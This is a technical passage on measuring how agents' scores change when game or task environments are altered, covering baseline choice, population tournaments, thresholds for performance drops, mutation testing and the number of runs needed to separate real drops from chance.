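A win rate in a competitive game can also be compared with chance, which is 25% with four equal players. If a rule change made Monopoly pure luck, the baseline agent's win rate would fall to 25%, a relative drop of 64%. Losing its advantage therefore can't fully explain a larger drop, such as the 96% under the auction rule. Either the rule hurts this agent more than its opponents, or many games end without a winner.

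The opponents also play under the new rule, so if a change harms all four players equally, the win rates may stay the same even though everyone plays worse. When players lost $500 at GO, the baseline agent won slightly more often, but its opponents may have coped worse without the agent playing better. VizDoom's win rate is easier to interpret in this respect because it measures how often the agent completed its task, not how often it outperformed other learning agents.

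An agent's baseline can depend heavily on its opponent. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) scored two-player poker by each player's share of the total cash at the end. One of their more elaborate strategies generally finished with 46% to 56% of the cash, but only 24% against a player that chose its actions at random. An evaluator could therefore describe the same agent as evenly matched or badly beaten before any change to the rules.

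### A population instead of one baseline

Kejriwal and colleagues avoid depending on a single baseline by having every agent play every other agent before and after each change. They record the results in a matrix, where *A*(*i*, *m*) is agent *i*'s score against agent *m*. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the two scores in any pairing add to 1. The agents never learn or adapt between environments, although some respond to their opponent's moves within a game.

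*Per-agent robustness* is an agent's average score after a change. For agent *i* under change *j*, with *n* agents in the population, it is

*r*(*i*, *j*) = 1/(*n* − 1) × Σ *A*_*j*(*i*, *m*),

where the sum covers every opponent *m*. *Global impact* is the average size of the shift across all pairings:

Impact(*j*) = 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ |*A*_*j*(*i*, *m*) − *A*_0(*i*, *m*)|,

where *A*_0 is the matrix from the original game and the sum covers every pair of different agents. The absolute value is essential. Because each pairing adds up to 1, the average score of the whole population is always 0.5, and without the absolute value every agent's loss would cancel an opponent's gain.

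Global impact can be large even when per-agent robustness shows no shift. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games, and that a change to the environment lowers all three win rates to 30%. Every agent's average win rate is 0.5 before and after, so per-agent robustness shows no shift. The global impact is 0.4, because the win rate in every pairing moved by 40 percentage points.

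The larger experiment used 30 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player originally got 6 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 10 and a lone cooperator got 0. Kejriwal and colleagues made 20 changes to these payoffs. Averaged over the 20 changes, the scores of 27 strategies differed from their original scores at the 99% confidence level, and one more differed at the 95% level. The other two did not differ significantly.

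The payoffs explain much of this result. Players who make the same choice earn the same amount, so one can get ahead only in a round where one cooperates and the other defects. Under seven of the 20 changes, the lone defector earns more in such a round, as in the original game. Under another seven, the lone cooperator earns more, and these are the seven that the paper lists as having high global impact. Under the remaining six, both players earn the same in every round, so every score is 0.5 whatever the strategies do. By this measure, those six changes are a single test repeated six times. They pull each strategy's average towards 0.5, which helps to produce a "significant" shift in any strategy that started well above or below it. The figure of 27 out of 30 therefore reflects the choice of changes as well as the fragility of the strategies.

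Kejriwal and colleagues ran 10 poker strategies under 5 rule changes, with 1,000 hands per pairing. Swapping the players' cards before the showdown had a global impact of about 0.09, meaning the average pairing's split of the cash moved by about 9 percentage points. Allowing only all-in bets or folds after the first shared cards had an impact of about 0.07, and the other three changes had clearly smaller impacts. The card swap mainly disrupted two very simple strategies, always trying to call and always trying to raise. An evaluator with a single baseline agent could have found the same rule disruptive or nearly harmless, depending on which strategy they picked.

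The random player had the highest average robustness in poker. The paper's explanation is that a random player has no pattern of play for a rule change to disrupt. But per-agent robustness measures only the score after the change, and before the change the random player was already taking 76% of the cash from one of the more elaborate strategies. Its high robustness may partly reflect a high starting score, so the measure needs to be reported with the original score, just as a single agent's win rate does.

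Global impact has the opposite problem, because it is above zero even when a change does nothing. If two evenly matched players played two sets of 1,000 independent games, a player's win rate would differ between the sets by about 0.018 on average through luck alone. Poker cash balances carry over from hand to hand, so their noise could be larger. An impact of a few hundredths is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs of the unchanged game.

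A population can also take a lot of computing. Thirty agents make 435 pairings for every version of the game, which is little work for short programs but a great deal for language-model agents working on long tasks. Using two baseline agents of clearly different strength, as Singh and colleagues did for their difficulty labels, takes far less computing. If the stronger agent's win rate barely drops and the weaker agent's drops sharply, the evaluator at least knows not to dismiss the change based on the stronger agent's result alone.

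## Setting a threshold for the performance drop

An evaluator who runs the baseline agent before and after a change to the environment needs a threshold for deciding whether the score shifted enough to keep the change. Some researchers accept any difference. Others require the shift to reach a multiple of the noise floor or a fixed share of the original score, or to pass a statistical test and meet a minimum effect size. The same results often pass one threshold and fail another.

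### Any difference at all

Dannenhauer and colleagues used the lowest possible threshold for their 136 changes to the data-network planning problem. A change counted as relevant if taking it into account altered the cost of the plan on even one of ten problems. They also gave the problems extra starting conditions that made the new action or event possible immediately, to give every change the best chance of showing an effect.

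Because those conditions favoured the changes, the researchers repeated the comparison on the sample problems that came with the planning domain. Every change again had some effect, though often a small one. The average cost in the unmodified domain was 647, so a difference of one unit, or about 0.15%, would have been enough to pass the threshold. The threshold therefore excluded none of the 136 changes.

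This rule makes sense when neither the agent nor the environment involves chance. Any difference is then real, and the evaluator can discard edits that have no effect without deciding how large an effect must be to matter. In a game of chance, almost any edit passes. Two Monopoly tournaments of 10,000 games under identical rules would produce exactly the same number of wins only about 0.6% of the time, so a rule change with no effect would pass more than 99% of the time.

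### Noise floors and fixed margins

The lowest band in the Monopoly study by Bercasio and colleagues starts at one standard deviation across the unchanged tournaments, or 45.66 wins. A threshold based on the noise floor adjusts to the environment, because a noisier game requires a larger shift. One standard deviation is lenient, since about a third of unchanged tournaments would land further than that from the average. An evaluator can use two or three for a stricter threshold.

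The noise floor also shrinks as the evaluator runs more games, and a stricter multiple does not solve this problem. For the Monopoly agent, one standard deviation of the win rate is 4.6 percentage points with 100 games but only 0.046 points with a million. A rule change that lowers the win rate by one point would fail the threshold in the first case and pass it easily in the second. A drop can therefore pass because the evaluator ran enough games to detect it, even if it is too small to matter.

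A fixed margin, such as the 9% that marks high viability in Monopoly, stays the same however many games the agent plays. However, the evaluator has to justify the number, and if the margin is smaller than the noise, a performance drop can exceed it by chance. Adding a significance test helps guard against such chance results, while the margin keeps the evaluator from accepting a change whose effect is trivial but statistically significant because of the large number of runs.

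### Cut-offs from mutation testing

Mutation testing, a method from software engineering, has produced some explicit rules of this combined kind. A developer plants a small fault in a program and checks whether the existing tests fail. The faulty copy is called a *mutant*, and a test that exposes the fault "kills" the mutant. When the program is a learning agent, the developer usually plants the fault in its training, and the tests are environments. An environment kills a mutant if faulty agents score differently there from agents without the fault. Mutation testing compares two kinds of agent in one environment, while a viability check compares one agent in two environments, but both need a rule for how large a difference counts.

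*New Formulation of DNN Statistical Mutation Killing for Ensuring Monotonicity*, a 2025 technical report, reviews the rules for counting a neural network mutant as killed. The most lenient resemble the data-network rule and require only one input that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong. Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, point out that a single disagreement is weak evidence, because training involves chance and two healthy networks trained on the same data can also disagree.

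They trained 20 healthy agents and 20 agents with each fault, then compared three rules.

- **Reward ratio.** The faulty agent's average reward must be below 90% of a healthy agent's in at least 80% of the 20 pairs. An earlier method by Lu and colleagues used a cut-off of 80% and did not require the result to hold across several pairs.
- **Significance and effect size.** The difference in rewards must have a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. The effect size, known as Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.
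- **Distance from healthy variation.** The same test must show that groups of healthy and faulty agents differ from each other more than groups of healthy agents do.

The rules gave different results for the same agents in the same environment. For agents trained on CartPole with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, the reward ratio detected 6 of 12 faults, the test on rewards detected 8, and the test on distances detected 10.

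*muPRL* (2024) applies Fisher's exact test to the numbers of successes and failures for each pair of healthy and mutant agents. A mutant counts as killed if at least half of the pairs give a p-value below 0.05, leaving out pairs in which the healthy agent is the weaker one. That exclusion makes sense in a search for faults, but in a changed-environment test it would hide any runs in which the change helped the agent.

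An effect size of 0.5 can correspond to very different losses for different agents. In the spacecraft game LunarLander, the healthy PPO agents of Tambon and colleagues averaged 262 points with a standard deviation of 16. Agents trained with another algorithm, DQN, averaged 155 with a standard deviation of 84. If the scores vary as much after a change as before it, an effect size of 0.5 is half a standard deviation, which is a loss of 8 points (3%) for PPO and 42 points (27%) for DQN.

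The effect size also depends on what counts as one result. If each Monopoly tournament is a result, half a standard deviation is 23 wins in 10,000, or 0.23 percentage points. If each game is a result, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points, so the required drop is 23 points, a hundred times as large for the same agent and number of games. An evaluator who adopts a minimum effect size therefore has to specify what counts as one result.

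### Points, percentages and scores above random

The two "high" cut-offs that Bercasio and his co-authors used are almost equal relative to the baseline. The Monopoly cut-off is a 9% change, and the VizDoom cut-off, a fall from 99.1% to 90%, is a relative drop of 9.2%. They differ more in percentage points, at 6.2 points for Monopoly (9% of a 69.43% baseline) and 9.1 points for VizDoom. An 8-point drop would therefore count as high in Monopoly but not in VizDoom.

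Choosing a relative or an absolute scale could also have affected which Monopoly rule changes were kept. If an evaluator had kept only changes that lowered the agent's win rate of 69.43% by more than 20%, averaged over the three seeds, eight of the 12 would have passed. With a threshold of 20 percentage points, only four would have passed. The other four lowered the win rate by between 14 and 19 points, which is more than 20% of 69.43% (about 13.9 points).

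Both scales treat zero as the natural bottom of the range, but in many games an agent that presses buttons at random still collects points. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, correct for this in their work on modified Atari games. They subtract a random agent's score in each environment before comparing:

Performance change = [(*M*_changed − *R*_changed) − (*M*_original − *R*_original)] / |*M*_original − *R*_original|,

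where *M* is the agent's score and *R* is the random agent's score. A value of 0 means that the agent's advantage over random play is unchanged. If the agent started out better than random, −100% means that it has lost its whole advantage, and +100% means that the advantage has doubled.

The correction can reveal a loss that is not visible in the raw scores. Suppose that an agent scores 1,000 both before and after a change, while the random agent's score rises from 200 to 600 because the change makes points easier to collect. The agent's advantage over the random agent falls from 800 to 400, so the formula gives (400 − 800) / 800, or −50%. The formula also puts games with very different scoring systems on a common scale.

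The formula is unreliable when the agent's original score is close to the random agent's, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the two scores are equal, the result is undefined. An agent that scores 220 against a random 200 has an advantage of only 20 points, so a fall of 15 points registers as −75%. For an agent that started at 1,000, the same fall is less than 2% of its advantage. A lucky run by the random agent in the changed environment can also have the same effect as a real drop in the agent's performance. An evaluator who uses this scale needs to require a minimum advantage in the original environment.

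Subtracting the random score doesn't correct for a change in the size of the game's rewards. If a change halves every reward, the agent's score falls from 1,000 to 500 and the random agent's from 200 to 100. The formula again gives −50%, although both play as before. Blüml and colleagues do not propose a cut-off, and they acknowledge that drops are hard to interpret without a common scale of difficulty for their variations.

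### Useful changes that cause no drop

A threshold on performance drops also rejects changes that create an opportunity the baseline agent fails to use. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes by how they affect the length of the best solutions. A *barrier* makes them longer, for example by requiring two keys for a door that needed one. A *shortcut* makes them shorter, for example by unlocking a locked door. A *delta* leaves their length the same, for example by changing which key opens the door.

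An agent that has learned to fetch the key can keep fetching it after the door is unlocked. Its score may not drop, because it still reaches the goal as reliably as before, but an agent that tried the door first would get there without fetching the key. Unlocking the door could therefore be a useful test of whether agents explore after a change.

The delta change produces the opposite result. Balloch and his co-authors trained an agent for 500,000 steps in a small grid with one door and two keys, then switched which key worked. The switch did not lengthen the shortest solution, but the agent's score immediately fell to 0.05, while a random agent scored zero. After about 300,000 more training steps, the agent's score had recovered only to about 0.8. The size of the drop reflects how badly the old strategy fits the new environment, which can differ greatly from how hard the new environment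 is.

Pinto and colleagues found similar mismatches in Angry Birds, where their labels *bonus*, *hazard* and *neutral* depend on the best achievable score. They rate an agent against the baseline agents' scores before the change (call this rating *a*) and against the baseline agents' scores after it (call this *b*). Since each rating is the agent's score divided by the sum of the two scores, the two can be combined to estimate how the baseline agents fared:

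baseline score after / baseline score before ≈ *a*(1 − *b*) / [(1 − *a*)*b*].

The table applies this to five of the published cases. The results are rough because the ratings are rounded averages over 50 trials and *b* covers only the last ten levels of each trial.

| Change | Category | *a* | *b* | Baseline score after, as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bonus | 0.54 | 0.51 | 113% |
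| 14 | Bonus | 0.48 | 0.65 | 50% |
| 1 | Neutral | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 18 | Neutral | 0.41 | 0.57 | 52% |
| 15 | Hazard | 0.12 | 0.74 | 5% |

Under change 14, the baseline agents lost about half their score, even though the best agents could score higher than the baseline agents had before the change. Requiring a 20% drop would keep changes 14, 18 and 15 and reject the other two. It would therefore keep one bonus and reject the other, depending on whether the old strategy happened to benefit.

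The effect of a change on performance also depends on the agent. Blüml and colleagues report that one variation of the Atari game Asterix lowered a DQN agent's typical score from about 10,200 to 3,800. The same variation raised the typical score of an agent trained with the IMPALA algorithm from about 3,500 to 240,000.

Counting shifts in either direction, as Bercasio and colleagues did for Monopoly, would help detect large rises like IMPALA's. It could still miss the unlocked door, because the baseline agent's score may not change. Finding such changes requires comparing the original agent with the best known solution in the changed environment or with an agent trained there. Balloch and colleagues also compare agents in the changed environment, but their *resilience* measure is the original agent's score minus a random agent's. It shows how much of the old strategy's value survives, not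 how much of the new opportunity the agent is missing.

### Drops that are too large

A performance drop can be too large for the test to be useful. If every agent wins nothing, as the baseline agent did under one VizDoom change, the test cannot rank them. In the normal-curve model used earlier for baseline win rates, the gap between two agents first widens and then disappears as the drop grows. Suppose the two agents win 90% and 80% of their games before a change, and the change moves both down by the same number of standard units.

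| Loss in standard units | Stronger agent | Weaker agent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 43.7% | 17.4 |
| 2 | 23.6% | 12.3% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.2 |

A change that lowers performance by one unit separates the agents better than the original game did, but one that lowers it by four units leaves them practically tied. The four-unit change would still rate as the best of the set under any threshold with only a lower limit.

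*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) sets both a lower and an upper limit on an agent's score in a new environment. POET is a program that generates obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains agents to cross them. It makes new courses by altering old ones, for example by widening the gaps or raising the stumps. It considers a new course only if the agent paired with it scores between 50 and 300. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the end with at least 230 points, and POET alters a course only after its agent has scored 200 on it.

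An agent that scored 200 on the old course can therefore lose up to 150 points, or 75%, before the new one counts as too hard. The lower limit is meant to exclude courses so difficult that training has nothing to build on. The upper limit is surprisingly lenient, since a course still qualifies if the agent reaches the end with 250 points, which already counts as solving it. POET partly compensates by admitting the lowest-scoring courses first when too many qualify.

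An earlier method that influenced POET was stricter, requiring that at least one existing agent could solve each new maze. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because it would reject slightly harder problems that an agent could soon learn to solve. They therefore designed their limits for training, and a score of 50 does not show that any agent can finish the course.

*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) calls POET's rule a criterion for "viability", a word Bercasio and colleagues also use. The two meanings conflict, because POET rejects a course with a score of zero, while the VizDoom change received a high grade for a win rate of zero.

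A threshold for the performance drop also depends on whether the evaluator clips the scores. *Enhanced POET* (2020) divides scores by 230 and clips the results to between 0 and 1 to illustrate how well agents cope with one another's courses. On that scale, an agent that falls from 300 to 235 shows no drop, although it has lost 22% of its raw score. The clipped scale is adequate for showing whether agents solve a course but would be a poor basis for a threshold on drops.

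Extremes are worth discarding in mutation testing for a similar reason. Tambon and his co-authors treat a fault as trivial if every test environment exposes it or none does. Six of their faults were so damaging that every environment exposed them, which made them useless for comparing how well the environments worked as tests.

### Working back from the decision

The same drop can be a reason to keep an environment for one purpose and to reject it for another. To expose faulty agents, Tambon and colleagues looked for "frontier" environments, which differ from the original as much as possible without significantly changing the rewards of healthy agents. In CartPole, they varied the masses of the cart and the pole, using repeated halving to narrow down the point at which those rewards changed significantly. A significant shift meant that the change to the environment was too large for their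 purpose, but in a viability check it would be a reason to keep the environment.

If the purpose is to decide whether an agent is safe to use under changed conditions, the threshold can be based on the consequences of its failures. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a week with a 94% success rate, and staff can repair up to 100 failures a week. They already repair 60, so if the success rate dropped by more than 4 percentage points, they couldn't repair all the failures. An agent that starts at 98% could drop by 8 points before reaching the same limit. The natural threshold in this case is therefore a 90% success rate after the change, and the size of the drop is secondary.

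If the purpose is to compare agents, the baseline agent's score after the change should leave room for others to do better or worse. In the normal-curve model, a small difference in skill produces the largest gap in win rates when the agents win about half their games. The gap is at least half that size when their win rates are between about 12% and 88%. An evaluator who accepts that loss of sensitivity could use 12% and 88% as limits for the baseline's win rate.

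Bercasio and colleagues graded 18 changes in the two games, and 14 of them left the baseline agent within those limits. All four changes outside the limits had high viability grades, while the only change with a medium grade, the $500 loss at GO, was within them. The agent's 69.4% win rate in unchanged Monopoly is also within the limits, so they need to be combined with a minimum shift in either direction, or with separate evidence that the change creates an opportunity the baseline agent misses.

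Before running the agent, the evaluator should fix the threshold and record its scale, direction, unit of analysis and method of combining seeds. Otherwise, the results can influence these choices. Monopoly change number 6 lowered the agent's win rate by an average of 20.1 percentage points, just enough to pass a 20-point threshold, but two of its three tournaments showed drops of 19.5 and 19.7 points. An evaluator would keep the change if the rule were to average the seeds, but reject it if all three had to pass.

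## Repeating runs to separate a real drop from chance

The three results for Monopoly change number 6 fell on both sides of the threshold, although the rule and the agent stayed the same. To interpret such results, an evaluator needs to know what differs between seeds and how much scores vary in the unchanged environment.

### What a seed varies

The word "seed" covers at least four sources of variation.

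- **Game luck** is randomness during play, such as dice rolls.
- **Layout** is the starting arrangement, such as where a VizDoom game places its enemies and health packs.
- **Agent sampling** is randomness in the agent's own choices. A language model usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so it can respond to the same prompt in different ways.
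- **Training** randomness includes the starting weights of a neural network and the experience it happens to learn from.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists the behaviour of external services and the design of the scoring function as further sources of variation in tests of language-model agents. A single global seed can mix the effects of several sources, so *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studied individual sources separately.

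The 20 unchanged Monopoly tournaments appear to have measured game luck alone, because the agent's wins varied almost exactly as much as they would if a fixed agent played independent games. The opponents' wins also fit this pattern, with an observed spread of 30.07 wins and a predicted spread of 30.3. The tournaments therefore don't measure how much results would vary if the agent were retrained. A second agent from the same training procedure might have had a baseline win rate well above or below 69%, and it might have coped differently with the new rules.

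Retraining an agent can change its score far more than luck during play can. Among the healthy DQN agents that Tambon and colleagues trained on LunarLander, the standard deviation of the scores was more than half the average.

Reinforcement-learning researchers learned to distrust small numbers of training runs about a decade ago. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A statistical test comparing the groups across the whole of training gave a p-value of 0.0016, low enough to suggest that they came from different algorithms. Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and the paper does not explain how the researchers chose this split, so the result may exaggerate how often seeds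 alone produce such a large difference.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also warn, in *How Many Random Seeds?*, that chance can produce a statistically significant difference. They compared two algorithms on HalfCheetah with five seeds each, using Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal spreads. The p-value was 0.031, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, although they state that the algorithms perform the same. According to Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that researchers had come to use only a few runs per task because they had moved to benchmarks that need more computation.

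The number of training runs an evaluator needs depends on the claim. One trained agent is enough to show that that particular agent fails after a change. To show that a training method produces fragile agents, the evaluator has to train several agents with it, because even 20 tournaments with one agent are a single observation of the method.

### False alarms at one standard deviation

The lowest Monopoly threshold is one standard deviation, or 45.66 wins. An evaluator who used this threshold and ran one tournament per change would accept about one in three harmless changes as meaningful tests.

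Running three tournaments helps only if the evaluator combines the results sensibly. The table gives the false-alarm rate for several ways of combining them, assuming the evaluator knows the original win rate exactly.

| Rule for accepting a change | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|
| One tournament shifts by more than 45.66 wins | 32% |
| At least one of three does | 68% |
| The average of three does | 8% |
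| All three do, in the same direction | 0.8% |

The original win rate is also an estimate. The standard error is 26.4 wins for the average of three new tournaments and 10.2 wins for the average of the 20 baseline tournaments, so their difference has a standard error of √(26.4² + 10.2²), or 28.3 wins. The threshold is then 1.6 standard errors, and about 11% of harmless changes pass.

Testing more changes makes a false positive more likely. If each harmless change has an 8% chance of being accepted, an evaluator who tries 12 of them has roughly a two-in-three chance of accepting at least one. Colas and colleagues describe a standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 12 changes and an overall level of 5%, each change must pass at about 0.4%, which here requires a shift of about 81 wins.

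These calculations cast doubt on the lowest threshold but not on the published grades, because the smallest shift Bercasio and colleagues reported for any rule and seed was about 280 wins, or six standard deviations.

### Running the unchanged environment again

A formula that assumes independent games accounts only for the randomness the evaluator thought of. As a broader check, the evaluator can treat the original environment as if it were a changed one, run it again with the same number of seeds, the same software and the same rule for combining results, and see whether it passes the test for a real drop. The differences between such repeats are the noise floor.

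This control can reveal an unstable simulator or a mistake in the code that collects the scores. It matters even more when another company hosts the model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) reports that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while keeping the same endpoint. It also reports that services that route requests to several providers could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. If an evaluator tests the original environment in March and the changed one in June, a model update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the changed environment. Alternating between the two environments over the same period makes this mistake less likely.

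A few controls can't measure a small false-alarm rate. If none of 20 empty changes passes, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that none would pass (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each control also needs as many tournaments as a real change, so at three tournaments each, 20 controls need 60. Where a formula fits as well as it does for Monopoly, we can calculate the rate from the formula and use a few controls to check for serious problems.

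### How many games a drop requires

A test can also miss a real drop. Its *power* is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. For two win rates, *p*₁ before the change and *p*₂ after it, the number of independent games needed in each environment is approximately

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The two *z* values from the normal curve are 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 5% and 0.84 for a power of 80%.

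The Monopoly agent won 69.43% of its games before the change, so a relative drop of 9% would lower its win rate to 63.18%. The formula gives 2.80² × (0.212 + 0.233) / 0.0625², or about 900 games before the change and 900 after it. The table shows the same calculation for all three Monopoly thresholds.

| Relative drop | Win rate after | Games in each environment |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 63.2% | 900 |
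| 4% | 66.7% | 4,400 |
| 0.66% | 69.0% | 160,000 |

Halving the drop to be detected roughly quadruples the number of games needed. Bercasio and colleagues played 30,000 games under each new rule, far more than needed to detect drops at the 9% and 4% thresholds. For a true drop of 0.66%, that many games would give a statistically significant result only about 36% of the time, even when compared with all 200,000 baseline games.

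Detecting a drop is easier than showing that it exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent plays 900 games in each environment and its measured win rate falls by 9%, or 6.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.9 to 10.6 points. The evaluator can conclude that the win rate fell, but the true drop could easily be less than 9%. If the true drop is exactly 9%, the measured drop will fall short of the 9% threshold about half the time, no matter how many games the agent plays. An evaluator who needs to be confident that a drop exceeds 9% should require the whole interval to lie above 9%.

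### Pairing runs before and after a change

An evaluator can often get more from the same number of runs by matching each run in the changed environment with one in the original. If *A* and *B* are the two scores, the variance of their difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance is positive when conditions that produce high scores in one environment also tend to produce high scores in the other. Subtracting one score from the other then removes some of the variation they share.

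*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can help when two language models answer the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half need to differ by about 11 points for the result to be significant without pairing. Pairing by question lowers this to about 8 points. If the evaluator also averages over many answers to each question, 2 to 4 points are enough.

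The paired terminal tasks of Singh and colleagues suit this method. The evaluator calculates the drop for each pair and analyses those drops. Pairing may help less here than in a comparison of two models, because a change can turn an easy task into one of the hardest. Performance on the original task then predicts performance on the changed version less well, and the covariance between the two shrinks.

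In games, testers can also pair runs by seed, so the agent faces the same dice rolls with and without the new rule. This works as long as both versions use the random numbers for the same purposes. Under the rule that charges $500 at GO, the two games are identical until somebody passes GO. That player then has less money and may decline a property or go bankrupt sooner, after which the same roll can go to a different player on a different square. The rule that lets players move only when the dice match can make the two games differ from the first turn.

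The Monopoly results show no sign that any of the three seeds was consistently lucky across rules. Seed 10 gave the agent its best result under six of the 12 rules, and seeds 5 and 999 did so under three each. A reliably lucky seed would have come first under nearly all of them. Giving every game its own seed would limit how far the dice sequences diverge between rules, because they would line up again at the start of each game. Using a separate random generator for each player's dice would keep the rolls matched for longer within a game.

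Pairing runs by seed is much less useful for language models. Wang calls a fixed seed "brittle" because it only works on exactly the same model. Even with the same model, a changed environment gives the model different text to read, which changes the probabilities of its later choices. Hosted models often don't offer a fixed seed. Pairing runs by task avoids this difficulty if the agent attempts each task several times.

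### How much language-model agents vary

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix reported problems in real software. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

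The standard deviation between complete runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, with a median of 1.5. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks in the R2E-Gym scaffold.

Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. At that setting a model should always choose the most probable token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can alter the probabilities slightly. In all six comparisons, the spread at temperature zero was at least as large as at the usual setting. For example, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They then searched different parts of the software, and only one fixed the problem.

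With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1. An evaluator who ran such an agent once before a change and once after it would see a fall of at least 2 points about one time in six, even if the change did nothing. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed in each condition as

*n* = 2 × [(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β) × σ / Δ]²,

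where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the difference to detect. At 80% power and 5% significance, a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs in each condition and a difference of 1 point takes 36. Two runs are enough for 5 points.

Those numbers apply to a benchmark of 500 tasks. Scores vary more between runs when there are fewer tasks, because less of the randomness averages out. With 87 tasks of a similar kind, a standard deviation of 1.5 points becomes 1.5 × √(500 / 87), or 3.6 points. Detecting a drop of 5 points would then take about 9 runs in each environment.

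The agents' scores vary less between runs than the formula for independent games predicts, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in the other scaffold, nano-agent. With 500 independent tries at that chance of success, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, but the observed value was 1.1. Tasks that the agent solves nearly every time, or almost never, add little variation between runs.

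### Repeated runs of the same tasks

This stability can give a false impression of precision when the evaluator generalizes to tasks outside the test. Wang separates two kinds of noise. *Prediction noise* comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Averaging over more runs reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

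Survey statisticians express the cost of repeated measurements with the *design effect*,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of measurements in each group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between groups. Dividing the number of measurements by the design effect gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative. Here each group is a task, and the measurements are repeated runs of it.

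The figures from Bjarnason and his co-authors imply a median ρ of about 0.5, although an estimate from ten runs is imprecise. With five runs per task, the design effect would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. Singh and colleagues made 435 runs with each model on 87 original tasks. For estimating how well the model does on tasks of this kind, those runs would be worth about 145 independent ones.

A before-and-after comparison needs its own calculation because pairing removes some of the differences between tasks. Suppose that a single attempt at a task has a variance of 0.11, as a spread of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies, and that the true drop varies between task pairs with a standard deviation of 35 points. For 87 pairs, the standard error of the average drop would be as follows.

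| Runs of each task | For these 87 pairs | For similar pairs in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 3.9 points |

The smallest adaptation gap that Singh and her co-authors measured was 9.1 points, for GPT-5.5 on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. With five runs per task and the assumptions above, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5 to 14 points for those tasks, but 0.5 to 18 points for similar tasks in general. Adding new task pairs would narrow the wider interval much more than running every task fifteen more times, which would narrow it only slightly.

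Scores can also vary more when tasks resemble one another. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026), a score on 100 school maths problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker for SWE-bench Verified, where the median correlation (ρ) between tasks from the same software project was only 0.034.

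A set of changed environments could have the same problem if it includes ten versions of one trick, such as replacing a familiar command with a fake. The evaluator would learn much more about that trick than about adaptation in general. Qiu found that estimating ρ from earlier results and widening the intervals accordingly restored their coverage to 93–98% for average success rates on such concentrated sets. Estimating the variation from the test itself worked less well when the test contained only a few groups.

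### Intervals from a handful of runs

Three or five seeds also give a poor estimate of the noise. After seven of the Monopoly rule changes, the agent won between 49% and 59% of its games, and luck alone would give each tournament a standard deviation of about 50 wins. The standard deviations calculated from three seeds ranged from 40 to 91. Three results from a process with a true standard deviation of 50 can easily give an estimate anywhere between 8 and 96, so this range does not show that some rules made the results more erratic.

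With only a few seeds, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the average is too narrow. If the results follow a normal curve, it contains the true value 81% of the time with three seeds and 88% with five, rather than the intended 95%. The correct multipliers are 4.30 for three seeds and 2.78 for five.

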